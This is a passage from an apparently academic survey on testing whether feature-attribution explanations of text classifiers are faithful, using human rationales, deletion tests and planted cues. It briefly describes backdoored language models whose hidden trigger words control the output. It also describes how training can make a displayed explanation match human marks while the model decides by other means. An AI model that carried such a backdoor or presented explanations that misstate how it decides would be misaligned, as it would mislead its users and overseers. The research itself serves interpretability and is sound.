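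Ju and colleagues tested whether a model needs the information that people need. They trained a BERT model on RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about documents, and it answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. They then replaced each question with an empty string. The model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. People would normally need the question, so a faithful explanation of this model could be very different from a human one.

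The experiment doesn't show that the model ignored the questions when it had them, because the answer options can reveal what is being asked. In the example the researchers print, the options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent", so the question is evidently about somebody's attitude. The model may have used the question when it was there and inferred it from the options when it was missing. An accuracy of 65.7% is also too low for the experiment to be good evidence about highly accurate models.

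A more direct approach is to treat the human marks as an explanation and run the faithfulness tests on them. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) did this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets and four kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees), an LSTM and RoBERTa. They subtracted the sufficiency drop from 1, so higher is better for both measures.

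Human marks did not consistently score well. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four models, yet in five of the six datasets the marks were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. Removing the marked words lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 on average but barely affected the two simpler models. Perhaps the simpler models' probabilities change little whatever is removed, in which case we can learn little about the marks from their high sufficiency.

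For RoBERTa, then, the human-marked words matter, but the rest of the text often supports the same prediction. Carton and colleagues print examples in which the marks do badly for different reasons:

| Text | What people marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about an album's release year | evidence without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| Comment with two insults | only one of them | 1.0 | 0.001 |
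| A man "sits" on a couch; the man is "laying" on it | the two verbs | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| Polite comment, label "no attack" | nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 |

The annotators left out something useful in the album and insult examples. In the couch example they marked the right words, but the model had not learned that sitting contradicts lying down. For the polite comment, the model predicts "no attack" even when the text is empty, so marking nothing looks almost perfectly sufficient.

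### Correcting for what the model predicts from nothing

To remove this last effect, Carton and colleagues compare each drop with the drop caused by deleting the entire text. With p(x) as the probability of the predicted class for the full text and r as the marked words,

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (p(x) − p(r alone)) / (p(x) − p(empty text))

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x without r)) / (p(x) − p(empty text))

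They clip both values to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.80 for the marked words alone, and 0.50 for an empty text. Normalised sufficiency is then 1 − (0.90 − 0.80)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. If the classifier also gave the empty text 0.80, normalised sufficiency would be 0, because adding the marked words would not change the probability.

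After this correction, the marks for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text. In FEVER, the difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims also disappeared, so that difference had come from the model's bias towards one answer. Film reviews and MultiRC still showed differences between classes.

The researchers also followed RoBERTa through its training. Accuracy levelled off after one pass through the data, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness sometimes kept changing considerably. Two versions of a model can therefore be equally accurate but depend on the human-marked words to different degrees, which weakens the argument from accuracy.

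The results are more favourable when the model sees only the marked words. In four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with only these words than with the full text, either without retraining or after retraining on the shortened texts. But the marks can reveal the label, because annotators chose them with a label in mind. In e-SNLI, they cover close to 40% of the text for entailment pairs and 16% for neutral pairs, so a retrained model could partly infer the label from how much text remains.

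Carton and colleagues then removed random parts of the marks in steps. If sufficiency falls slowly and comprehensiveness falls fast, the marked words are redundant. A few of them are enough, and once some are back in the remaining text, the model can use those instead. The opposite pattern means that the words depend on one another. Marks for film reviews, single sentences from reviews and personal attacks were mostly redundant, while marks for e-SNLI and MultiRC showed more dependence. Redundant marks help explain why a faithful explanation can have low recall.

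Results vary among later models too. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, all with 110 to 160 million parameters. When given only the human-marked words, BERT generally became less confident in the correct class, while ModernBERT generally became more confident. On e-SNLI, BERT differed strongly from the other three. How closely a model's evidence resembles the human marks thus depends on the model as well as the dataset, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee a close resemblance.

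Even an explanation that matches the marks perfectly might not match human reasoning. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. An annotator who marks "delight" has given a good reason for the label, but that reason may not be what led to the judgment.

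### Comparing methods on one fixed model

Most benchmarks compare several attribution methods on the same trained classifier. The classifier relies on the same evidence whichever method is tested, so if that evidence differs from what people marked, every method's score should fall. On this view, human marks can rank methods even if the absolute scores mean little.

A simple model shows what this requires. Let q be the share of a method's top words that the classifier really relied on. Let o be the share of those correct words that people marked, and b the share of the method's wrong words that people marked. The method's precision against the human marks is then

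precision = q × o + (1 − q) × b

If o and b are the same for all methods, precision rises with q whenever o is greater than b, and the ranking is right. If b differs between methods, the ranking can be wrong:

| Method | q | o | b | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Half wrong, with errors on ordinary words | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Half wrong, with errors on words people tend to mark | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

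Half the words that the method with the highest precision selects are wrong. Holding the classifier constant doesn't prevent this, because the bias is in the method.

The ranking also becomes less reliable as o approaches b. With o at 0.3 and b at 0.2, the method that is mostly right scores 0.29 and the one with errors on ordinary words scores 0.25. Chance could easily reverse that order in a small test set. If people marked the classifier's words less often than other words, the better method would score lower.

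Carton and colleagues' results suggest that o is often greater than b for a model like RoBERTa, though they didn't measure either quantity. The assumption that b is the same for all methods is harder to defend. Brinner and Zarrieß's smoothness penalty made a method select phrases, as people do, which raised its IOU F1 but didn't make it more faithful by their deletion test. Human marks are therefore a safer guide for comparing methods that select text in similar ways, such as integrated gradients with 20 steps and with 50, than for comparing a method that selects phrases with one that selects single words.

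### The argument against using human marks

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against using any human judgement of explanations to test faithfulness. They argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also advise against using human-provided labels, because an explanation should work for wrong predictions too, and a test based on the right answer favours explanations of what the model *should* have done.

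When people mark the evidence in advance, nobody has to rate an explanation, but the objection still applies because annotators can't identify which evidence the model used.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) goes further and recommends against using plausibility at all to evaluate or optimise explanation methods in explainable AI (XAI). Measuring plausibility is common. The paper cites a review of 181 papers that proposed an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, and 68 of them (38%) measured plausibility.

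The paper also uses a causal diagram to argue that plausibility can't indicate faithfulness. In the diagram, plausibility is calculated from the explanation and the human marks, and faithfulness from the explanation and the model, so the two scores are independent once the explanation is known. The conclusion is too strong. The scores can be independent for any given explanation and still be correlated across explanations, which is all a benchmark needs. If a model relies on evidence similar to what people mark, explanations that report this evidence will score higher on both.

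The paper's argument about fixed models is more convincing. If the model stays the same, choosing a more plausible method can only make the explanations look better, including those of wrong predictions, without improving the predictions themselves. The paper calls a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction misleading because it encourages the user to accept the error.

To test this, the researchers applied 16 attribution methods to classifiers that grade brain tumours from MRI scans. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This follows partly from the definition of "misleading", which required an explanation's plausibility to exceed the probability of the correct label by a large enough margin. That probability is the same for every method, so a method with higher plausibility will almost inevitably exceed the margin in more cases. The methods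 also differed in faithfulness, and the data were images, so the size of the effect in text is unknown.

### What plausibility is worth to users

People can benefit from an explanation they find plausible whether or not it is faithful. The same paper reports data from 35 neurosurgeons who each graded 25 tumours with an AI model's help and rated its explanations from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.5 when the neurosurgeon's final decision agreed with the model's and 3.8 when it did not. The researchers could not tell whether neurosurgeons who agreed had accepted the model's advice or reached the same answer independently. Still, an analysis that controlled for case difficulty found that plausible explanations increased agreement.

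Agreeing with a model more often helps only if the extra agreement is with correct predictions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, and the doctor accepts 70% of the model's suggestions, regardless of whether they are right. Their combined accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87%, which is worse than the model alone. The paper proves that in this set-up a team can't be more accurate than its better member when plausibility is unrelated to correctness.

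If the doctor instead accepts 95% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones, and is right on 80% of the rest, the team reaches about 95% accuracy. Explanations would therefore be useful if they looked plausible for right predictions and odd for wrong ones.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasons. The researchers therefore reject users' performance as a measure of faithfulness. They also reject agreement with human marks.

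### Why deletion tests can't settle it

Deletion tests avoid human marks by removing words from the text and observing the model. But as with occlusion, a drop in confidence may come from the broken text rather than the missing words.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider a reply to this objection. For a given trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the drop. The output of a model trained on sentences with missing words might have changed differently, but that doesn't affect the argument because it would be a different model.

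Hase and colleagues accept this reply but argue that the result still falls short of what people expect from an explanation, which is that it reflects what the model learned from data. The model never learned how to treat a broken text, so its output depends partly on its random initial weights.

Their example is a BERT model that classifies single words by sentiment. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose two training runs both give "delight" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.30. Masking "delight" lowers the probability by 0.05 in the first run and by 0.65 in the second, even if the two classifiers' outputs match on every real word.

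To address this, they add a masked copy of each text to the training data. Each copy keeps the original label and a random 5 to 50% of the tokens. On six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points and made the models much less sensitive to masking. But it can't help someone who has to explain an existing model, because the retrained model may rely on different words.

Ju and colleagues raise a different objection, that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes one word at a time is occlusion, so occlusion is bound to score well on it.

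They showed this with a BERT sentiment classifier and three attribution methods. Leave-one-out occludes a word by deleting it. Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives and averages the results. HEDGE scores a passage after replacing the other words with padding. The table shows the average change in probability for three versions of the test, where higher is better.

| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads unimportant words |
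|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the version of the test that works most like the method itself. The researchers designed the padding test to favour HEDGE, which came last in all the other versions, so that column shows what a biased test could do rather than what the usual tests do. Marg's lead over leave-one-out in the replacement test is also small. But deletion and replacement are both common, and the choice between them changed which method scored best.

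Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods. That may be too strict, since deletion tests have the advantage over human marks that their results depend on the model. The word-list lookup gets the same agreement score whatever classifier it is used to explain, but its comprehensiveness will be low for a classifier that ignores the listed words. A method that wins under deletion, masking and replacement has passed a harder test than one that wins under only one of them.

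### When attribution methods agree with each other

Researchers can also compare attribution methods with one another and trust an explanation more if several agree on it. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) describe the reasoning behind this in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*. A single trained model should have only one true ranking of the words for each decision, so if two methods rank them differently, at least one is wrong.

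The measured disagreement depends heavily on the choice of correlation. Earlier studies used Kendall's rank correlation, which counts how many pairs of words two methods put in the same order. Jukić and colleagues give an invented example in which both methods clearly pick out "great":

| Method | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
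| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Of the 21 pairs of words, the methods agree on the 6 that include "great" and disagree on the other 15, so Kendall's correlation is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's correlation is 0.99 because it uses the size of the scores, and the tiny differences among the other words barely affect it.

Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation for this reason, but it has the opposite weakness, since one large score can hide disagreement about the rest. Suppose both methods give "great" a score of 1. One also gives "old" 0.3, the other gives "Rashomon" 0.3, and all other scores are zero. The correlation is still 0.89, although the methods disagree about the second most important word. Reporting both correlations would show whether the methods disagree about important words or only unimportant ones.

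The next table shows results on IMDB film reviews for an LSTM with attention and for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Deep-SHAP is a variant of DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP is a variant of integrated gradients, both based on Shapley values. Each cell gives Kendall's correlation, then Pearson's.

| Pair of methods | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.51 |
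| Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.29 / 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 0.28 / 0.60 | 0.13 / 0.27 |

The perfect agreement between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP is no evidence that either is faithful, because Deep-SHAP is a version of DeepLIFT and can share its mistakes. Agreement between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients would be more informative, since they are less closely related, but they hardly agree on DistilBERT.

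Jukić and colleagues could raise agreement by changing how they trained the models. Inside a network, the vectors at different positions tend to become similar as they absorb information from the whole sentence. One remedy, called tying, adds a penalty to the training:

penalty = (1/T) Σ ‖h_t − e_t‖², for t = 1, …, T

Here h_t is the network's internal vector for word t, e_t is that word's embedding, and T is the number of words. The penalty keeps each h_t close to e_t. For DistilBERT on short film-review texts, it raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.28 to 0.60, while F1 fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

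Agreement may have increased because the model became easier to explain, not necessarily because the explanations became more faithful. If words interact less inside the network, it behaves more like a linear model, and many attribution methods give identical scores on a linear model.

Agreement was also lower on easy texts, which the model classified correctly after every pass through the training data, than on uncertain ones, which it got right after only some passes. On the short film-review texts, the average correlation was 0.24 for the easy texts and 0.36 for the uncertain ones, and the other three datasets showed the same pattern. Jukić and colleagues suspect that easy texts contain many cues for the same label, so changing any one of them barely affects the output. This fits the redundancy that Carton and colleagues found in human marks for film reviews. It may therefore be hardest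 to say which words mattered in a model's most confident correct predictions.

Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that using agreement as a test assumes most methods are close to the truth, which nobody can verify without knowing the model's real evidence. They recommend combining agreement with other tests. The results can still conflict because, as Sun notes, the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary with the task and the model. Researchers can learn part of a model's real evidence by planting a cue in its training data, but this doesn't show the relative importance of the other words.

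## What do tests with planted cues show?

A researcher who controls a classifier's training data can make one word determine the label, and then knows in advance what a faithful explanation must highlight. Suppose the researcher inserts the invented word "zark" into many of the training reviews and labels them all positive, whatever they say. The trained classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 if a text contains "zark" and 0.50 if it doesn't. It then receives the text "the plot is thin zark but the acting is a delight".

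An annotator marks "delight", since "zark" means nothing to a person. Two attribution methods each give one word a score of 1 and all others 0:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted word | zark | delight |
| Token F1 against the human mark, K = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average precision against the human mark | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Drop in probability without the highlighted word | 0.49 | 0 |
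| Precision against the planted cue | 1 | 0 |

The figure of 0.20 holds if ties are broken at random. A completely random ranking would average 0.27. The faithful explanation scores lower because it always ranks an unmarked word first.

Something similar happens in models with a backdoor, a hidden cue that an attacker plants to control the output. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows a sentence in which "brilliant" contributes most to the prediction until the trigger word "entirely" is inserted. "Entirely" then gets the high score, although it does not indicate whether a film is good.

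### Planting the cue and checking the model

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues at Google Research, turned this idea into a test for text classifiers in 2021. It has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of cue, such as a single word that decides the label.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the cue at random positions, and let the cue set the label. Add these texts to the original training data, and make a test set in which every text contains the cue.
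3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same kind on the original data.
4. Check that the first model labels almost all the planted test texts correctly and that the second does no better than guessing.
5. Have each attribution method rank the tokens in the planted test texts.
6. Measure how close to the top the cue is.

The researchers planted three kinds of cue, using tokens absent from the original data. With a single-token cue, one token means class 0 and another means class 1. With a token-in-context cue, these tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present. With an ordered pair, both class tokens are present and the first one determines the label. Order also matters in real shortcuts. Film-review classifiers learn to ignore most of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", but the same words scattered through the text don't form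 a rating.

They planted each cue in SST-2, in longer film reviews from IMDB, and in Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. This made each dataset 20% larger. They then trained a BERT model and an LSTM on each version. These models scored at least 99.7% on the planted test sets, where models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the models had also learned the real task.

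This check doesn't establish that the models use both tokens of a two-token cue. Every planted test text contains the complete cue, so a model that used only the class token and ignored the third token would also get them all right. The researchers tried to discourage this by putting lone cue tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels. Testing the models on texts with half a cue would show whether this worked. If a model did use only one of the two tokens, a method that highlighted only that token would lose half its precision, even though it had correctly identified what the model used.

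### Which methods put the cue first

Bastings and colleagues tested four families of attribution methods in more than 20 configurations per model. Precision is the share of the top k tokens that belong to the cue, where k is 1 for single tokens and 2 for the other cues. The table shows selected results. Each cell gives the precision for single tokens, tokens in context and ordered pairs.

| Model and method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
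|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient averaged | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
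| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |
| LSTM, random | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.06 |

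The gradient norm, which other researchers had dismissed because it is unsigned, finds nearly every cue on BERT. On the LSTM, it finds about half of the tokens in two-token cues. Gradient times input works fairly well on the LSTM but badly on BERT.

A second measure, the mean rank, is how far down the ranking one must go to find the whole cue. For the LSTM's single-token cues in Toxicity, the gradient norm has a precision of 0.37 but a mean rank of 2, so it usually ranks the cue one place too low. Gradient times input fails more seriously on the LSTM's two-token context cues in IMDB. Its mean rank there is 212, so at least one of the tokens is often far down the ranking.

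Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm makes the method unreliable on BERT. The cue comes first in 41% of IMDB reviews with a single-token cue, yet its mean rank is 132. In the other 59%, the rank must therefore average about 223, near the bottom of a typical review. The method puts the cue either first or close to last, whereas added noise would scatter it over the whole ranking.

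BERT's design suggests a reason. Before BERT processes a token's embedding, it subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their spread. Adding the same small amount to every entry therefore does not change the output, so the entries of the gradient must add up to zero. Their average should then be zero for every token, so the software is ranking tokens by rounding errors. These errors are largest at the cue, where the gradient is largest, but their sign is arbitrary.

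The division has a similar effect, since lengthening or shortening an embedding also changes nothing. This could be why gradient times input fails on BERT. It could also be why integrated gradients with a zero baseline has exactly the same precision in all nine cases, since its path only lengthens the embeddings.

Other settings mattered for particular methods. Integrated gradients on BERT did better with mask tokens as the baseline than with zeros, but going from 100 to 1,000 steps hardly helped. Explaining the probability instead of the raw score cut the precision of integrated gradients with the mask baseline from 0.69 to 0.27 on Toxicity's single tokens, but made little difference to the other gradient methods. LIME's precision on the same texts rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000.

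For BERT, human marks would have led to a similar choice of method, because gradient norms were also closest to human rationales in Atanasova and colleagues' study. For LSTMs, the two kinds of test favor different methods. The gradient agreed with human marks better than gradient times input did on all three datasets in that study, but gradient times input found planted cues better than the gradient norm in seven of nine cases here. The LSTMs and tasks also differed, so the human marks may not explain the disagreement. Scoring the same trained models against human marks and planted cues would show whether they do.

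Each result comes from one training run, so small differences mean little. But the gap between the gradient norm and the average on BERT is large and appears on every dataset. The gradient norm also worked well for grouping texts. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) represented SST-2 texts by the gradient norms of their words and grouped similar texts together. One group contained all 227 texts with a planted two-token cue and no others, so a developer could have found the cue without knowing what to look for.

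### Networks built by hand

Even with a planted cue, researchers use the model's accuracy to infer what it does. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this inference by setting every weight in four small LSTMs by hand. One checks whether a string has more a's than b's. Two check whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a with a b somewhere after it. The fourth reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next.

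The two letter-pair networks always give the same answers but work differently. One keeps counters for letters and pairs, while the other is an automaton that stores only its current state and the last letter. For "aacb", the answer is yes because of the b and the a's before it. On the counter network, occlusion gives both a's a score of zero because either one is enough for a yes. On the automaton, gradient times input and LRP credit only the final b, although the answer would be no without the a's.

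Hao also repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. Removing letters from these strings always leaves another valid string, so the usual objection to deletion tests doesn't apply. The table shows the average percentage of the string removed, where lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Gradient, summed | 97.8 | 96.0 |
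| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients is nearly perfect on one network and nearly random on the other, and someone explaining a trained LSTM doesn't know which of the two networks their model resembles.

Hao concludes that the plain gradient is the worst of the five methods, but this is partly because its entries were summed. In the counting network, the two entries for each letter are equal and opposite, so every letter gets zero. Taking the norm instead would have given every letter the same positive score, which is the right size but lacks the sign. The norm would also have failed on the bracket network, which is so saturated that the gradients are zero.

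In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built networks for tables of numbers, each with one known behaviour. When two inputs cancelled each other out, Shapley sampling had an average squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.175 for gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. One network also revealed a discrepancy between DeepLIFT's original design and its version in Captum, a widely used software library. The error on that network fell from 62.9 to zero once the researchers chose the right output and normalised the scores as recommended in the original design. Comparison with human marks would probably not have revealed this discrepancy, because a low agreement score has many possible causes.

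Hand-built networks often have extreme weights and artificial tasks. Bastings and colleagues therefore preferred planted cues, since their models still had to learn a real task from real text.

### Weaker cues and larger models

A cue that always decides the label is stronger than most accidental patterns. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used the names of real actors instead. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews. In the training data, one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

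With the names planted in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews was 84% with the original actors and 54% with the "bad" actor. At 1%, the model misclassified almost every review whose planted actor contradicted its sentiment. Accuracy on such reviews still fell by 4 points when an actor appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and only 80% of these had the matching label.

When the planted name is a weak cue, researchers can't assume that it should rank first, since the model may decide many reviews mainly by other words. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore tested whether each method gives the planted name a higher score than a random name in the same review. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. Their own method, which traces scores through the attention heads that push the model towards a label, matched LIME on one measure of separation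 and beat it on another. But they designed it after studying how these models process planted names, so the test suits it unusually well. They warn that in other texts it could give a high score to a full stop because the model has gathered information from earlier words there.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to answer any prompt containing a trigger word with one fixed token. A second version did this more reliably but got worse at other tasks. The scores below are higher when more of the attribution falls on the trigger.

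| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP, another way to estimate Shapley values | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order on both versions, but the low scores in the first column are hard to interpret. The methods may have failed, or that version may have relied less on the trigger. A planted cue is supposed to remove this ambiguity. In the second column, occlusion has ideal conditions because a single word determines the prediction and no other word can replace it.

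Integrated gradients comes last on both versions. Lee and colleagues suggest that its straight path passes through points that don't correspond to any word. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a related problem in language models, where the gradient along the artificial part of the path is concentrated overwhelmingly on the first few tokens, whatever they are, which distorts the average.

The comparison on Llama did not include the gradient norm, the best method for BERT, so it can't show whether that method also works on larger models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. For 60 language model errors, researchers masked the top-ranked tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. They had to mask an average of 3.7 tokens with a standard gradient method, but only about 1.7 with a version of LRP. The test had no known evidence to check the rankings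 against, so it may favour one method for reasons other than how well it finds evidence.

Researchers can also use known triggers to test explanations of a model's internal parts. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a planted trigger makes a language model continue in French. Some internal features get high attribution scores because they help produce the French words, but changing them doesn't control the backdoor, so researchers who relied on the scores alone would have picked the wrong features.

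### What a planted word leaves unknown

A program that highlights any word missing from a dictionary would find an invented token like "zark" every time without using the classifier, much as a list of positive words finds "delight". Lone cue tokens in ordinary texts can help detect this. They look just as odd but don't determine the classification, so a faithful method shouldn't usually rank them first. Spotting odd words also helps less in Eshuijs and colleagues' comparison with random names, because both words are names.

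The planted cue also doesn't show how the other words should be ranked. A model that classifies the "zark" review as positive may also use "delight" as evidence for that label and "thin" as evidence against it. Bastings and colleagues repeated their experiments on texts where the cue contradicted the original label, with very similar results. The cue can evidently outweigh the rest of the text, but the rest may still contribute. The test would give the same score to two methods that both put "zark" first, even if one ranked the remaining words correctly and the other ranked them in reverse.

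Real models may also use a cue only under certain conditions. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) covers this case for images, with models that rely on the planted feature, the true one, or both. Even the context cues in text, a simple version of this case, lowered the precision of gradient times input on the LSTM from 1.00 to 0.35. A method that passes the single-token test may therefore fail when a prediction depends on two words together.

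Some evidence has no specific location in the input. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) planted watermarks in photographs of birds, and also used blurring and changes in brightness, which can affect a whole picture. A text classifier might respond to a review's length or sarcastic tone. In that case, no single word is the right answer, so a test that counts how often the cue ranks first can't be applied.

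Natural cues also differ from planted ones in that a model may not use them even if they predict the label, as the word "never" predicts contradiction in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to e-SNLI. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI. They had a language model rewrite texts to remove a cue without changing the correct label, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. By this test, BERT relied on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six. For sentiment, they found cues associated with the labels, but none that the models used.

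Such rewrites could provide reference evidence closer to real language than "zark". If removing "never" lowers the probability of contradiction, an attribution method that assigns it no importance has probably missed a word that affects the prediction. But this evidence is less certain than with a planted cue, because the rewrite may change more than the cue. The test also measures an average effect over many texts, so it can't establish how highly "never" should rank in any one of them.

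## What happens when models are trained to agree?

Researchers can train models so that their explanations match human rationales. This can raise the agreement score in two ways. The classifier may start to rely on the words that people mark, so that a faithful explanation now highlights them. Or it may classify texts as before, while only the attribution scores shown to the user shift to the marked words. In the second case, the agreement score would measure how well the training worked, but not how the classifier decides.

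### How the marks enter the training

A neural classifier learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when its output is wrong. The usual classification loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. To use human marks, researchers add a term:

total loss = classification loss + λ × alignment loss

The alignment loss is high when the explanation strays from the marks, and λ sets how much that counts. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, which introduced supervised rational attention (SRA), the explanation consists of attention weights, and

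alignment loss = (1/T) Σ (a_t − r_t)², for t = 1, …, T

Here T is the number of tokens, a_t is the attention weight of token t, and r_t is 1 if people marked the token and 0 if they did not.

Suppose people marked "acting is a delight" in the ten-word review. If the attention is spread evenly, every weight is 0.1 and the alignment loss is 0.33. If the four marked words share all the attention equally, the loss falls to 0.225. It can't go lower because the weights must add up to 1, so the four marked words can't each have a weight of 1. With λ = 10, as in the main SRA experiments, moving the attention to the marked words lowers the total loss by 1.05. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.59.

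Other researchers use variants of this loss. Kamp and colleagues replace the squared differences with cross-entropy and weight the two losses equally. A gradient-based attribution score can also replace a_t. LIME is harder to use this way because its scores come from a separate regression.

Researchers can also train the classifier on the marked words as additional short texts, without including the explanation in the loss. Or they can train a separate program, an explainer, to predict which words people would mark, and leave the classifier unchanged.

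### Steering one attention head

BERT's standard version has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, and every head computes its own attention weights. SRA trains one of these 144 heads on the marks and presents its weights as the explanation. The researchers varied λ on HateXplain. The last column is the classifier's own F1, averaged over the three classes:

| λ | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Classifier's macro-F1 |
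|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.671 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.694 |

Agreement rose sharply and accuracy hardly changed. About two thirds of the rise in IOU F1 came with a λ of only 0.05. At that setting, moving all attention to the marked words in the ten-word example would lower the total loss by just 0.005. If the classifier had relied on this head for something else, such a small reduction in loss should have had less effect. The choice of head also made little difference, since all twelve heads in that layer reached an IOU F1 between 0.53 and 0.55 when trained on the marks. It seems that almost any head can learn to reproduce the marks while the other 143 do the classifying, although these numbers don't prove this.

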